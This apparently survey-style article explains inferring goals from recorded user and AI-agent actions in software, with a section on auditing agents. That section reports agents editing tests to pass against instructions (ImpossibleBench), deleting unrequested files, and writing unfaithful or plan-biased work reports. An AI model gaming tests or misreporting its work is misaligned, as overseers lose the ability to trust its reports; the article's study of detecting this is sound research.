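# Inferring goals from the recorded actions of users and AI agents in software environments

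## Trajectories, goals and the inference problem

Goal inference means working out what an actor was trying to achieve from a record of what it did. In a software environment, such as a web browser, phone, operating system or code repository, the record consists of clicks, keystrokes, commands and file edits, together with what the screen or program returned. The actor may be a person or an AI agent, meaning a language model that operates software on its own, either with a mouse and keyboard or through tool calls (structured requests to, for example, run a command or read a file). The observer who reads the record may also be a person or a program.

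### What a trajectory contains

Researchers call such a record a trajectory. Li and Cai (2026), in *ReflectPO*, a method for training agents to recover from their own errors, give a definition that suits most agents. Each task has a context, which holds the instruction, any constraints and a description of the available tools. The agent takes an action, the environment changes its state and returns an observation, and both join the history on which the agent bases its next action. Definitions differ in small ways. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, a survey, place an opening observation before the first action. With the context written in as well, a trajectory is

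τ = (c, o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁, oₙ)

where c is the context, each o is an observation (a screenshot, a tool result, a message) and each a is an action. For an AI agent the record sometimes also includes the reasoning that the model wrote out before acting. The full state of the machine, with every file and account on it, mostly stays out of view.

A policy is the rule by which an actor chooses its next action. It is usually probabilistic, with π(aₜ | hₜ) denoting the probability of action aₜ given the history hₜ up to that point. An AI agent's policy is a real object, consisting of the model and the software that runs it, whereas a person's policy is a modelling assumption.

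Three short trajectories show how much recorded actions vary. The shell session is invented. The other two come from datasets that *Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories* (Berkovitch, Caduri and colleagues, 2025) used to test whether models can infer a user's goal.

| Setting | Observations and actions | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Shell | `df -h` (the disk is 97% full); `du -sh *` (a list of folder sizes); `rm -r old_build` (no output) | Free some disk space |
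| Browser | Screenshots of a travel site, with clicks on "Unique Experiences", "Up to 1 hour" and a four-star filter | Find experiences in London that last at most an hour and have four stars or more |
| Phone | Screenshots, each with the position of a tap marked on it | Set an alarm |

After two commands, the shell user might only have been curious about what was filling the disk. The deletion makes the stated goal likely. The record of the three browser clicks doesn't include the word "London", so an observer can learn of it only from the screens. The phone record has only coordinates for the buttons, so the observer has to read the images.

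A person's trajectory normally doesn't include an instruction, and the observer wants to recover roughly what that instruction would have been. Berkovitch and colleagues therefore describe goal identification as the reverse of automation, in which an agent receives an instruction and must produce the actions. This meant they could reuse datasets built for automation by swapping the inputs and outputs.

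### What is particular to software

People do much of their work on computers by typing, and what they type often comes close to stating their goal. *TextOnly* (2025) found that searching was the most common purpose of typed text in the phone use it examined, and that 14 of the 20 most frequent text functions were searches. *An Empirical Study of Proactive Coding Assistants in Real-World Software Development* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in programming, in which a developer copied a note about retrying failed calls to an outside service, wrote a reusable piece of code that retries a call, and then opened a file full of such calls. The developer intended to apply the new code to those calls throughout the project, and an observer could infer most of this intent from the copied note.

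Software can also run again from the same starting point. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers and phones, restores a saved virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) on Linux, Windows and macOS, clones a simulated phone for iOS, and resets Android devices by script. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) resets between single actions, saving the screen, memory and disk, trying one candidate action, then restoring everything and trying the next. An observer can therefore change one feature of the situation and run an AI agent again to see what it does, a considerable advantage over observing people, who can't be returned to an earlier state. Pages from the live internet can still change between attempts.

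The records can be long. Successful sessions in the University of Rochester's *Linux Plan Corpus*, a collection of shell sessions labelled with their goals, average only 6.1 commands, but people needed an average of 67.54 steps for the tasks in Shen and colleagues' benchmark. The median recording in *AgentHorizon*, a set of human desktop sessions (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026), has 121 steps. Longer records do not contain proportionally more evidence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 agent actions in which only two changed anything outside the agent's own workspace. One renamed an account, and the other sent a message to the wrong person. Repeated failure also lengthens a record, and can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty.

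A record may also reflect more than one goal. *Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a study of phone logs, defines a user intention as a coherent objective behind an unbroken run of actions. One session may contain several intentions, as when someone looks for a restaurant and then books a ride. On phones, a switch between apps often marks the boundary, but Li and colleagues found that programmers move from refactoring a function to investigating an error without any clear break.

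### Helping a user and checking an agent

There are two main reasons to infer a goal from a trajectory. The first is to help the person who produced it. An assistant that watches someone book a flight could offer a hotel for the same dates, and one that watches a programmer could offer to finish a tedious change. The person has little reason to mislead the assistant and can easily reject a bad guess. Researchers can also establish the true goal fairly easily, either by assigning it before the session or by asking, as in the phone study, where participants wrote a short statement of intention when they switched apps.

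The second reason is to check what an AI agent is pursuing. This is harder, even though the auditor can read the agent's instruction. An agent pursuing another goal, such as a high score or a satisfied user, would still carry out most of the assigned work, because the work serves that goal too. Most steps in its trajectory would therefore be about equally likely under the instruction and the other goal, and the few that differ may look like blunders. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of reported incidents, considers a coding agent that deletes files nobody asked it to delete. The agent may have been pursuing an objective in conflict with the user's, or it may have misunderstood or lost track of the instruction. The study treats the boundary between scheming and ordinary error as blurred, and its classifier labels doubtful cases as ordinary error by default.

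Another difficulty is that the agent writes part of the evidence. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, distinguish the plan an agent states, the log of tool calls it executes and the report it gives at the end. The surrounding software writes the log, but the agent writes the plan and the report. Across 5,851 real coding sessions, the final report referred to about one action in eleven. Brevity accounts for much of that, since the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. More worryingly, the further an agent had strayed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich caution that this pattern does not establish intent.

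Accuracy is a separate problem from coverage. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports against the preceding records and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24% of them. They count claims that merely go further than the evidence as unfaithful, so the figure is not a rate of lying. This study and the previous one used the same collection of sessions, SWE-chat, so they are not independent samples of how agents behave. Reading an agent's reasoning or questioning it directly may not give an accurate account either. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) describe a model whose reasoning justified its actions with invalid claims and whose answers to questions did not match what it did. An auditor does better to treat an agent's statements as further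 actions that need explaining.

### What an inferred goal looks like

Methods of goal inference return their answers in four forms, and the form limits what the answer can be used for.

The most natural way to express a goal is a sentence, such as "book a table at a sushi restaurant nearby". A sentence can express almost any goal, but it is unclear how much detail to include. Berkovitch and colleagues point out that the user in that example may have wanted this particular restaurant, any sushi, or any restaurant in the area, and the same clicks are consistent with all three.

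Another form is a choice from a list. The observer starts with a set of candidate goals and gives each a probability or a score. The plan-recognition methods that *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) reviews usually produce this kind of output. The Rochester sessions fit this form well because their labels come from 19 goal templates with blanks to fill in. A list makes scoring simple and uncertainty explicit, but it excludes any goal that its author did not think of.

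A goal can also take the form of a reward function, a numerical score of states or actions that represents what the actor is trying to maximise. It can capture trade-offs that a short sentence leaves out, such as how much delay an actor will accept to avoid a risk. Benchmarks also have reward functions, but these measure the designer's idea of success, which the agent may or may not be pursuing. Shen and colleagues, for example, score each run by R(τ) = g(sₙ), where sₙ is the final state of the machine and g is a program that inspects it. Recovering the agent's own reward function from its behaviour requires strong assumptions, including that the agent acts optimally. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes these assumptions as unlikely to hold for language-model agents.

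Finally, the answer may be a judge's verdict on whether the trajectory fulfils a stated instruction. In one recording from Lù and colleagues, the instruction called for a triangle in a logo and the finished design had a pentagon, so the correct verdict is failure. That verdict does not show whether the actor misread the instruction, slipped, or wanted a pentagon.

### Weighing candidate goals with Bayes' rule

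Whatever the form of the answer, the underlying reasoning has a standard mathematical description. Let g be a candidate goal. Its prior, P(g), is its probability before the observer looks at the actions, and takes account of the instruction and anything else known in advance. Its likelihood, P(τ | g), is the probability of the observed actions if the actor had that goal. Bayes' rule combines them into a posterior, the probability of the goal in light of the actions:

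P(g | τ) = P(g) × P(τ | g) ÷ Σ P(g′) × P(τ | g′)

The sum over all candidate goals g′ makes the posteriors add up to one. The likelihood is the product of π(aₜ | hₜ, g) over all the actions. The environment's responses cancel out as long as they depend on the actor's actions and not on its goal.

Suppose a user tells a coding agent to fix a failing test. A test runs part of a program and compares the result with an expected value. The agent changes the expected value instead of the program, and the test passes. The agent's goal might have been to repair the program, to get a report that all tests pass, or to correct a test that was wrong. The input numbers below are invented for illustration.

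| Candidate goal | Prior | Likelihood of the edit | Posterior after the edit | Likelihood of reading the specification | Posterior after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing the program | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.17 |
| Getting a passing report | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Correcting a wrong test | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.8 | 0.75 |

The prior favours repair because the user asked for it. The edit has a likelihood of only 0.02 under repair because it is a strange way to repair a program, but it is an obvious step under either of the other goals. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.018, 0.025 and 0.030, and dividing each by their sum, 0.073, gives the first set of posteriors. Repair has fallen from 0.90 to about 0.25, but the leading goal has reached only about 0.41, so an observer who chose it would probably be wrong.

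Now suppose the log also shows that the agent had earlier read the specification, the document that sets out what the program should do. An agent that suspects the test is wrong has more reason to read it than one that only wants a passing report. Multiplying in the likelihoods for this step raises the probability of "correcting a wrong test" to about 0.75. The calculation makes the simplifying assumption that reading the specification doesn't change how likely the edit is under each goal. The observer also needs to read the specification, because if it plainly agreed with the old expected value, an agent trying to correct wrong tests would have had no grounds for the edit, and the likelihood of the edit under that goal should fall sharply.

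Published work shows that an innocent explanation is worth considering when an agent edits a test. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026), a benchmark on keeping tests in step with a changing program, allows for legitimate updates that change only the expected values. Agents also edit tests routinely. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found changes to test files in 37% of 1,259 performance fixes by coding agents, and most of those files already existed.

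There is also evidence for the less innocent explanation. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered tests so that they contradicted the specification, told agents to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, and counted every pass as cheating. GPT-5, a leading model at the time, passed 76% of the tasks in a version of the benchmark built from large software projects. But an agent that changes such a test back to the correct value has, in a sense, corrected a wrong test, so a pass shows that the agent broke an instruction without showing what its goal was. On another version, a stricter prompt cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, which shows how much likelihoods depend on context.

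Small changes in the inputs can change which goal is most probable. If the likelihood of the edit under "repairing the program" were 0.06 instead of 0.02, repair would be the leading candidate after the edit, at about 0.50. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the likelihoods come from a planning program, a trained model of the actor or a language model's judgement. An agent's closing message that it has fixed the failing test barely helps distinguish the three goals, because the agent would probably write it under any of them. If two goals make every observed action equally likely, a longer record of the same kind will never distinguish them, a problem called non-identifiability.

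## Describing a user's goal from one recorded session

The most direct way to infer a goal is to give a language model the whole recorded session and ask for one sentence describing what the user wanted. The observer doesn't have to list candidate goals or calculate their likelihoods, because the model draws on what it learned in training about why people do things on computers. The method therefore works on almost any website or app. Testing it is harder, because people can word the same goal in many ways and a description can be partly right, such as one that gives the correct destination for a flight but the wrong date.

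Berkovitch and colleagues at Google Research made the task testable by reversing automation datasets, so that the instruction a person was recorded carrying out serves as the correct answer. This setup assumes that the session succeeded, so it excludes failed or abandoned attempts. It also assumes that when a recording fits several goals, the correct answer is the most likely one given the kinds of instruction in the dataset, which therefore supplies the prior in Bayes' rule.

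### When two descriptions state the same goal

To score a model's description of a user's goal, Berkovitch and colleagues had to decide whether it means the same as the original instruction. They first define when a trajectory fulfils a request. It fulfils a request for a transaction, such as buying something or changing a setting, if it completes what the request specified. It fulfils a request for information if the screens provided that information, even alongside other things.

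They then say that description A satisfies description B if, on the given site or app, every reasonable trajectory that fulfils A would also fulfil B. For example, "Purchase the earliest train ticket to Edinburgh" satisfies "Purchase a train ticket to Edinburgh", because anyone who buys the earliest ticket has bought one. The reverse is not true, because a traveller could buy a later ticket. Two descriptions match fully if each satisfies the other, and partially if only one does. Full matches can be worded quite differently. "Find a large dining table" fully matches "Find a dining table for 10-12 people" on a site that classes tables of that size as large.

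The word "every" matters because a site's content changes. If the cheapest flight to London costs $450 today, "book the cheapest flight to London" still doesn't satisfy "book a flight to London under $500", because the cheapest might cost more on another day. Default settings can make a less specific request satisfy a more specific one. If a pizza site preselects the large size, "order a pepperoni pizza" satisfies "order a large pepperoni pizza".

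The instructions to annotators are stricter than the definition in one respect. Anyone who reserves a Chevrolet Colorado truck has reserved a truck, so under the definition the specific description should satisfy the general one. Under the instructions, usually neither satisfies the other, because the two requests might lead to different trucks on another day. This moves some pairs from partial match to no match, but it shouldn't affect the full-match rate, since such pairs wouldn't match fully under either rule.

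### How people and models compared

For the web, Berkovitch and colleagues used Mind2Web, a collection of 2,350 tasks on 137 websites. For phones, they used Android in the Zoo, a filtered selection from a larger set of Android recordings. The web screenshots showed whole pages, with a median height of 4,200 pixels, so the researchers cropped each one around the element the user had clicked and drew a red box around that element. The box shows details that a text label can't, such as which of twenty "Add to Cart" buttons the user pressed.

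Two language-processing specialists who had not seen the datasets each wrote descriptions for 50 web and 50 phone sessions. The models were GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both leading systems in early 2024. Human annotators judged about 100 descriptions from each model for each dataset.

| Comparison | Web: full match | Web: partial | Phone: full match | Phone: partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person and original instruction | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
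| Person and other person | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro and original instruction | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo and original instruction | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.19 |

On phones, two people reading the same recording nearly always agreed with each other about the goal, but they matched the original instruction only about three-quarters of the time, often because the recording lacked the necessary information. For example, if the instruction was to turn Wi-Fi on and it was already on, the recording showed someone opening the Wi-Fi settings and stopping, so both readers described that.

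In 72% of the web sessions, both readers' descriptions matched the instruction and each other. The readers disagreed with each other about as often as with the instruction. In one session, the user booked a truck that had 12-inch wheels and was also the cheapest on the list. Both readers wrote that the user wanted the cheapest truck, which was the more probable explanation because no earlier click showed any interest in wheels, but the instruction had specified the wheels.

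The 80% and 76% figures are the rates at which people's descriptions matched the original instruction. *Small Models, Big Results* (Cohen, Halpern and colleagues, 2025) describes them instead as the rates at which people's descriptions matched each other, and treats them as a practical upper bound for the task. The difference between the two measures is small on the web but large on phones, where people matched each other 94% of the time. A model could also exceed the bound, because a model trained on a dataset can learn its patterns, such as which details its instructions usually mention, and so guess things that a newcomer to the dataset would not.

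Between 78% and 88% of the models' descriptions stated a goal that the session did fulfil, so many of the failures came from choosing the wrong level of detail. GPT-4 Turbo was often too general. It tended to describe navigation, and for some shopping sessions it missed the main purpose and gave goals such as logging into an account. Gemini was often too specific. It would give the full product name of a headset, including the colour and the compatible consoles. Both models also wrote goals that the user could not have had at the start. For example, if a user looking for recent news about Apple stock clicks on an article, a model may report that the user wanted to read that particular article.

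Some errors came from misreading the screen. The models often misjudged whether a phone setting had ended up on or off, a mistake the human readers never made when the goal was specific and unambiguous.

Human judging is slow, so Berkovitch and colleagues also had GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, decide whether descriptions satisfied each other. They measured its agreement with people by kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

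κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ the rate expected by chance. The automatic grader reached 0.48, whereas pairs of human judges reached 0.77 on the same question for web sessions and 0.86 for phones. The grader gave Gemini a full-match rate of 0.54 on the web, close to the human verdict, but only 0.36 on phones against 0.57 from people. Part of that gap comes from the data. The people had first thrown out 17% of the phone examples, and the grader scored the full test set. Even so, a kappa of 0.48 is too low for fine comparisons between models.

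### Scoring a description fact by fact

A verdict of match or no match also discards useful information. Caduri, Efros and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Fact*, proposed a score that gives credit for the parts of a goal that a model gets right. A language model splits the original instruction into atomic facts, meaning pieces of information that do not divide further, and this list then stays fixed for all the systems under test. The grader splits the predicted description in a similar way and checks the facts in both directions:

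- precision = the share of predicted facts that the instruction supports
- recall = the share of the instruction's facts that the prediction supports
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the instruction was to book a business-class flight to Paris and the model wrote "book a flight to Paris". The instruction has three facts: booking a flight, Paris and business class. The prediction has two of them and no wrong ones, so precision is 1, recall is 0.67 and F1 is 0.80. If the model had written "first-class" as well, one of its three facts would be wrong and F1 would fall to 0.67. BiFact (the spelling used in later work) therefore gives a lower score for a wrong detail than for a missing one.

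On pairs that people had already labeled as matching or not, BiFact agreed with the labels more closely than the earlier automatic grader did, with a kappa of 0.508 against 0.395. The earlier grader was right about 91% of the pairs it labeled as matches, but it found only 38% of the real matches. BiFact found 80%, but about a third of the pairs it labeled as matches were wrong. Its main strength is scoring details. On 36 pairs that people had split into facts by hand, its F1 scores had a correlation of 0.781 with theirs.

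All facts count equally towards F1, so a description can score well with the right city, date and number of guests while misstating what the user wanted to do there. An F1 of 0.75 therefore does not mean that a model identified three-quarters of the goals.

### Summarising each step first

Cohen and colleagues, a team that overlaps with the previous two, wanted a model small enough to run on a phone, so that recordings of people's screens would not have to leave the device. Small models did poorly when given a whole session at once. They failed to cover the full trajectory when told to reason step by step, and left out details when trained directly on pairs of sessions and instructions. The researchers therefore split the task into two steps.

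In the first stage, the model looks at one interaction at a time, together with the one before and the one after. The neighbours help because the effect of a click often becomes visible only on the next screen. Cohen and Halpern (2026) explain in *Small models, big results* that the prompt contains three questions: what is relevant on the screen, what the user just did, and what the user might be trying to accomplish. For someone filtering a list of tours in London, the model might answer that the page lists tours with a choice of durations, that the user limited the results to one hour, and that the user may be short of time.

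The method then deletes the third answer, which is a guess about the user's intentions. The researchers had found that small models speculate about intentions even when not asked to, so the method gives them a separate field for it. This keeps the speculation out of the other two answers, where it could mislead the next stage.

The second stage takes the remaining summaries in order and writes a single description of the goal. Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned a model to do this, which means they trained it further on examples of the task. Training it on each session's summaries paired with the original instruction taught it to invent details. If an instruction mentions a date that the summaries omit, for example, the model learns to add details that are absent from its input. The researchers therefore had a large language model remove from each training instruction anything the summaries did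 not support.

They tested the method with two small models, Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B and Qwen2 VL 7B, on Mind2Web and on AndroidControl, a set of 15,283 recordings of people using phone apps. For comparison, they prompted the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro to reason step by step. They scored the results using BiFact F1.

| Model and method | Mind2Web | AndroidControl |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 8B, one prompt | 0.659 | 0.594 |
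| Gemini Flash 8B, fine-tuned on whole sessions | 0.653 | 0.611 |
| Gemini Flash 8B, two stages | 0.752 | 0.630 |
| Qwen2 VL 7B, one prompt | 0.563 | 0.538 |
| Qwen2 VL 7B, fine-tuned on whole sessions | 0.610 | 0.506 |
| Qwen2 VL 7B, two stages | 0.623 | 0.608 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, one prompt | 0.730 | 0.634 |

The two-stage method improved both small models on both datasets. The evidence that it lets a small model beat a large one is weaker. The small model's lead on Mind2Web, 0.752 to 0.730, is not much bigger than the standard deviation of 0.016 across repeated scorings. It led by 0.817 to 0.756 on websites absent from the training data, but the two models were level on new tasks, at 0.732 and 0.731. The small model had also been trained on 900 Mind2Web sessions, whereas the large one had only a prompt. Cohen and Halpern later called the results comparable, which seems fair. Cost is a stronger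 practical reason to use the method. It takes two to three times as much computation as a single prompt to the same small model, but Gemini 1.5 Pro costs over 30 times as much per token, the unit of text by which providers charge.

Removing one component at a time shows what each contributes on Mind2Web:

| Version | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.752 | 0.814 | 0.746 |
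| Without neighbouring interactions | 0.711 | 0.794 | 0.698 |
| With free-form summaries | 0.731 | 0.791 | 0.737 |
| Without fine-tuning | 0.724 | 0.719 | 0.802 |
| Without cleaning the training instructions | 0.738 | 0.756 | 0.773 |

Context from the neighbouring screens contributed most. Fine-tuning and label cleaning both made the model get fewer facts wrong but leave more out. That tradeoff would probably benefit an assistant that acts on its guesses, but someone searching old sessions for any mention of a trip might prefer the wordier version.

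The first-stage summaries dropped 16% of the facts in the instructions, and the second stage then dropped 18% of those that remained. The second stage also invented 8% of the facts in the final descriptions. Of the rest, 20% came from the summaries but were not in the instructions, and were either misreadings of the screen or true details unrelated to the goal. The researchers examined 20 examples by hand and found six cases of misread screens, six of incomplete summaries and eight of omissions in the second stage. Later research has treated describing single steps as a separate problem. *GUITrans2Act* (2026), for instance, converts pairs of before-and-after phone screens into descriptions of the operation between them.

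### Text, screenshots or video

These Google methods take screenshots and a short text label for each action as input. Of two other systems from 2024, one used less input and the other used more.

*SummAct* (Zhang, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) uses only text. It writes each action as a line that names the interface element, its label, the operation and any value chosen, such as selecting "Pickup" from a box labelled "Reservation type". A language model with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) first groups these lines into sub-goals, guided by examples that three experts annotated. A fine-tuned version of the same model then combines the sub-goals and actions into one sentence describing the user's goal.

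Ordinary fine-tuning produced fluent but vague sentences, so Zhang and colleagues changed what the training rewards. A language model learns by reducing its error on each successive token, and they doubled the weight of the error on tokens that carry details from the interface:

L = Σ Kⱼ × ℓⱼ, with Kⱼ = 2 for tokens carrying such details and 1 for all others

where ℓⱼ is the usual error on token j. In one session the user looked for a campground in Orlando for two adults from March 29 to 30. With the extra weight the model recovered all of this. Without it, the model wrote that the user wanted hotels in Orlando in March, having ignored a click on a button marked "Find a KOA", the name of a campground chain. Sub-goals helped in a different way, by keeping the model from fixing on a single phrase. A user who opened a forum about work and saved a rising post wanted to do just that, but a version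 without sub-goals took the headline of the post to be the subject of the search.

Zhang and colleagues report a cosine similarity of up to 0.842 between the predicted and true goals. This measure compares numerical representations of two sentences, and it can be high even when the sentences differ in an important detail. Caduri and colleagues tested a measure of this kind against human judgements of whether two goals matched, and found an agreement (kappa) of only 0.316. A separate test gives better evidence that the predicted goals are useful. Adding SummAct's description of the goal to the list of past actions raised a model's accuracy in predicting the element a user would interact with next from 31.2% to 46.8% on unfamiliar kinds of website.

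*UI-JEPA* (Fu, Anantha and colleagues, 2024), work done largely at Apple, takes 16 evenly spaced frames from a screen recording as input. The system first trains on unlabelled recordings with parts of the video hidden, including whole frames. It learns how screens tend to follow one another by using the visible parts to predict a numerical representation of the hidden ones. A small language model then learns from a smaller set of labelled recordings to turn these representations into a sentence describing the user's goal. The complete system has 4.4 billion parameters.

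On one of the two datasets, the system scored 64.5 on a 100-point similarity scale for kinds of goal that had appeared in training, about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 64.8. For new kinds of goal, it scored 52.2 and Claude scored 60.4. On the other dataset, which covered only ten kinds of goal, the system fell from 71.6 on familiar kinds to 38.1 on new ones, while Claude fell from 62.2 to 56.3. Even for familiar kinds of goal, the score overstates how well the smaller system did, because three of its four measures count shared words, which favours a model that has learned the phrasing of the labels. On the fourth measure, which compares meaning, Claude led by 76.6 to 66.5 on the first dataset.

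Each kind of input leaves something out. A text log omits everything the user saw but did not choose, such as a cheaper flight listed next to the one they booked, which may be the best evidence of what they cared about. Screenshots taken at each action show the alternatives but miss what happens between actions. Video can in principle fill those gaps, but sampling 16 frames from recordings that average more than 700 will miss a good deal. Fu and colleagues also found that their system struggled to capture written text, and they improved its results on familiar goals by adding the words from the last frame separately.

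Which input works best is still unknown, because the three systems used different models, datasets and scores. Cohen and colleagues wanted to compare their system with the other two but could not. SummAct's code was released shortly before their deadline, without its full prompts. Fu and colleagues had not released the code for running UI-JEPA, and the licence on the UI-JEPA data did not allow Cohen and colleagues to use it in their lab.

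### When the record does not contain the goal

In Mind2Web, annotators checked that each recording matched its instruction. AndroidControl did not include this step, and some of its recordings don't show what the person was asked to do. Cohen and colleagues describe an instruction to delete all emails from a certain sender when the inbox held none. The person looks, finds nothing and stops, so the recording doesn't show that the goal was to delete emails.

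Other instructions contain remarks about things that could not appear on screen, such as being hungry before ordering an olive pizza. The researchers used a language model to remove these remarks, but they still had to change about 30% of the 100 cleaned labels they checked by hand. Much of the apparent difficulty of phone sessions came from the labels. When the researchers scored the models against labels that experts had written after viewing the recordings, the two-stage method's score rose from 0.596 to 0.701, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rose from 0.635 to 0.724, close to its score on Mind2Web.

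In the emails case, however, the original label was correct, because the person was trying to delete emails. An expert who replaces it with "search for emails from this sender" describes the recording better but the user's goal worse. Scores against expert labels measure how well a model interprets the recording, while scores against the original instructions measure how often it identifies the actual goal from that recording. An assistant's usefulness depends on the second measure, where some error will remain however good the model becomes, because some recordings don't show enough of the user's goal.

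A system can report that the evidence is insufficient to infer a goal. The prompt that *DeskForge* (2026) uses to label single desktop actions allows the model to give this answer. The tests described so far always require a goal and give no credit for recognising that one can't be inferred.

### What has changed since 2024

The scores above come from GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the Gemini 1.5 models, which are now several generations old. Cohen and Halpern's account from January 2026 still reports only results for Gemini 1.5 and Qwen2, and there seems to be no published rerun of the match test with models from 2026. Current models read screens far better, so errors such as confusing the final state of a switch have probably become rarer. The gap between people's descriptions and the original instructions should have changed much less, because it came from information missing from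 the recordings.

Researchers now routinely use goal description as a step in building other systems. *TeleTune* (Chen, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.4 write the missing goals for Mind2Web recordings, then used these goals to learn reusable written advice for an agent. The agent then completed 80.6% of its tasks on live websites. Because it received the true goal of each new task, this result is at most indirect evidence that the inferred goals were good. *M²-Miner* (2026) generates training data for phone agents by having a model write an instruction for a recorded path, and *Video2GUI* (2026) extracts pairs of instructions and actions from tutorial videos.

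Generating training data is easier than inferring a user's goal. M²-Miner prompts a model for a request that the trajectory could accomplish, so any description the trajectory fulfils is acceptable. By that standard, even the 2024 models succeeded about 80 to 90% of the time. An assistant needs to identify the goal the user actually had, and a model's success at writing training instructions doesn't directly show that it can do this.

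The recordings also differ from everyday use. In Mind2Web, people carried out a task fixed in advance, and each task stayed on a single website. Ordinary users change their minds, and Yan and colleagues found in phone logs that they pursue several goals in one session. Recordings of agents may be a poor substitute for recordings of people. *FC-MIR* (2025), a study of phone use, built one test set from an agent's sessions and collected 50 more sessions from real users because agents and users might behave differently.

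In *GUIDE*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) used more realistic tasks. They recorded 54 novices for a total of 67.5 hours in programs such as Photoshop, PowerPoint and Excel. The tasks were open-ended and participants thought aloud, so the labels could reflect goals that participants formed as they worked. The models received only the screen recordings and had to pick the user's immediate aim from four options. They also had to identify the user's state, such as exploring or frustrated, and whether the user needed help and what kind.

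Eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached at most 44.6% accuracy in identifying the user's state from nine options, and at most 55.0% on help. Much of the difficulty is that the same actions can have opposite meanings. A user who presses undo five times may be lost, or may be comparing two versions of a design. When Yang and colleagues told the models the user's state and intention, accuracy on help rose by as much as 50.2 percentage points for the weakest model. This suggests that the weakest model struggled mainly to work out what the user was doing and why, and could often choose suitable help once it knew.

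## Splitting long activity records into goals and predicting the next

Ordinary use of a phone or laptop produces a continuous stream of activity instead of separate sessions with one goal each. The observer has to find where each goal starts and ends before describing it. An assistant also has to predict the user's next goal, because an offer to help with something the user has just finished comes too late to be useful.

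Yan and colleagues turn this into a joint task. The observer divides the record into segments, each with a first action pᵢ and a last action qᵢ, and writes a description Iᵢ of the goal behind each one. It then predicts the next goal:

Îₜ₊₁ = f(I₁, …, Iₜ, T, P)

where T is the current time and P is a profile of the user, which a language model writes from the user's earlier activity. In terms of Bayes' rule, prediction is an attempt to get the prior right, since the user has not yet taken any action towards the next goal.

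### How a wrong boundary produces a wrong goal

The following stream is invented.

| Step | Time | App | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6:02 | Maps | Search for "sushi" |
| 2 | 6:03 | Maps | Open the page for Hana Sushi |
| 3 | 6:05 | Messages | Open the chat with Sam |
| 4 | 6:05 | Messages | Send "Hana Sushi at 7:30?" |
| 5 | 6:09 | Ride app | Enter Hana Sushi as the destination |
| 6 | 6:10 | Ride app | Set the pick-up for 7:10 |
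| 7 | 6:10 | Ride app | Confirm the booking |

The steps divide naturally into finding a sushi restaurant (steps 1–2), inviting Sam (3–4) and booking a ride to the restaurant (5–7). If the observer places the second boundary one step late, the middle segment contains a message to Sam and a ride destination, which looks like arranging a ride for Sam. The last segment has a pick-up time but no destination. An assistant that infers goals from these segments might offer to send Sam the driver's details, when it would be better to offer to reserve a table for two.

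Yan and colleagues' segmentation measure counts a segment as correct only if both its ends are right. The one misplaced boundary makes two segments wrong, so this division would score one out of three.

Unbroken segments can't represent a goal that the user leaves and returns to. If the user goes back to Maps after step 4 to check the opening hours, the restaurant search occupies two stretches with a message between them. *PIRA-Bench* (Chai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by treating a stream of screenshots as a union of sets, one for each goal and one for noise such as idle scrolling. The screenshots in a set need not be adjacent. Neither scheme can mark a goal as revised. If Sam writes back to rule out sushi and the user searches for pizza, both schemes would list two goals without showing that the second replaced the first.

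### Phone logs with stated intentions

Yan and colleagues' benchmark, Act2Intention, starts from logs that a smartphone manufacturer collected from 90 participants in March and April 2024. Participants stated their intention each time they switched apps. These statements are better evidence of a goal than labels an outsider writes afterwards. But the procedure also starts a new segment at every switch, even if the user is only checking an address.

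The researchers then used language models to generate more activity, across 52 apps in all. Ten annotators rated the realism of a small sample from each subset without knowing which subset it came from.

| Subset | User profiles | Intentions | Actions | Realism (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activity | 90 | 13,149 | 134,542 | 4.19 |
| Generated activity, real profiles | the same 90 | 17,678 | 181,131 | 3.91 |
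| Generated activity, generated profiles | 270 | 41,684 | 389,693 | 3.55 |
| Total | 360 | 72,511 | 705,366 | |

Only 18% of the intentions are real, but the test data are entirely real. One test set contains the last fifth of the records from 80 participants. The other contains the records of the remaining ten participants, whose data were not used in training. The table below shows average results for four open models with seven or eight billion parameters, except in the last column, which covers only three of them.

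| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After | After, on new users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segments with both ends right | 7% | 98% | 89% |
| Similarity of described goal | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
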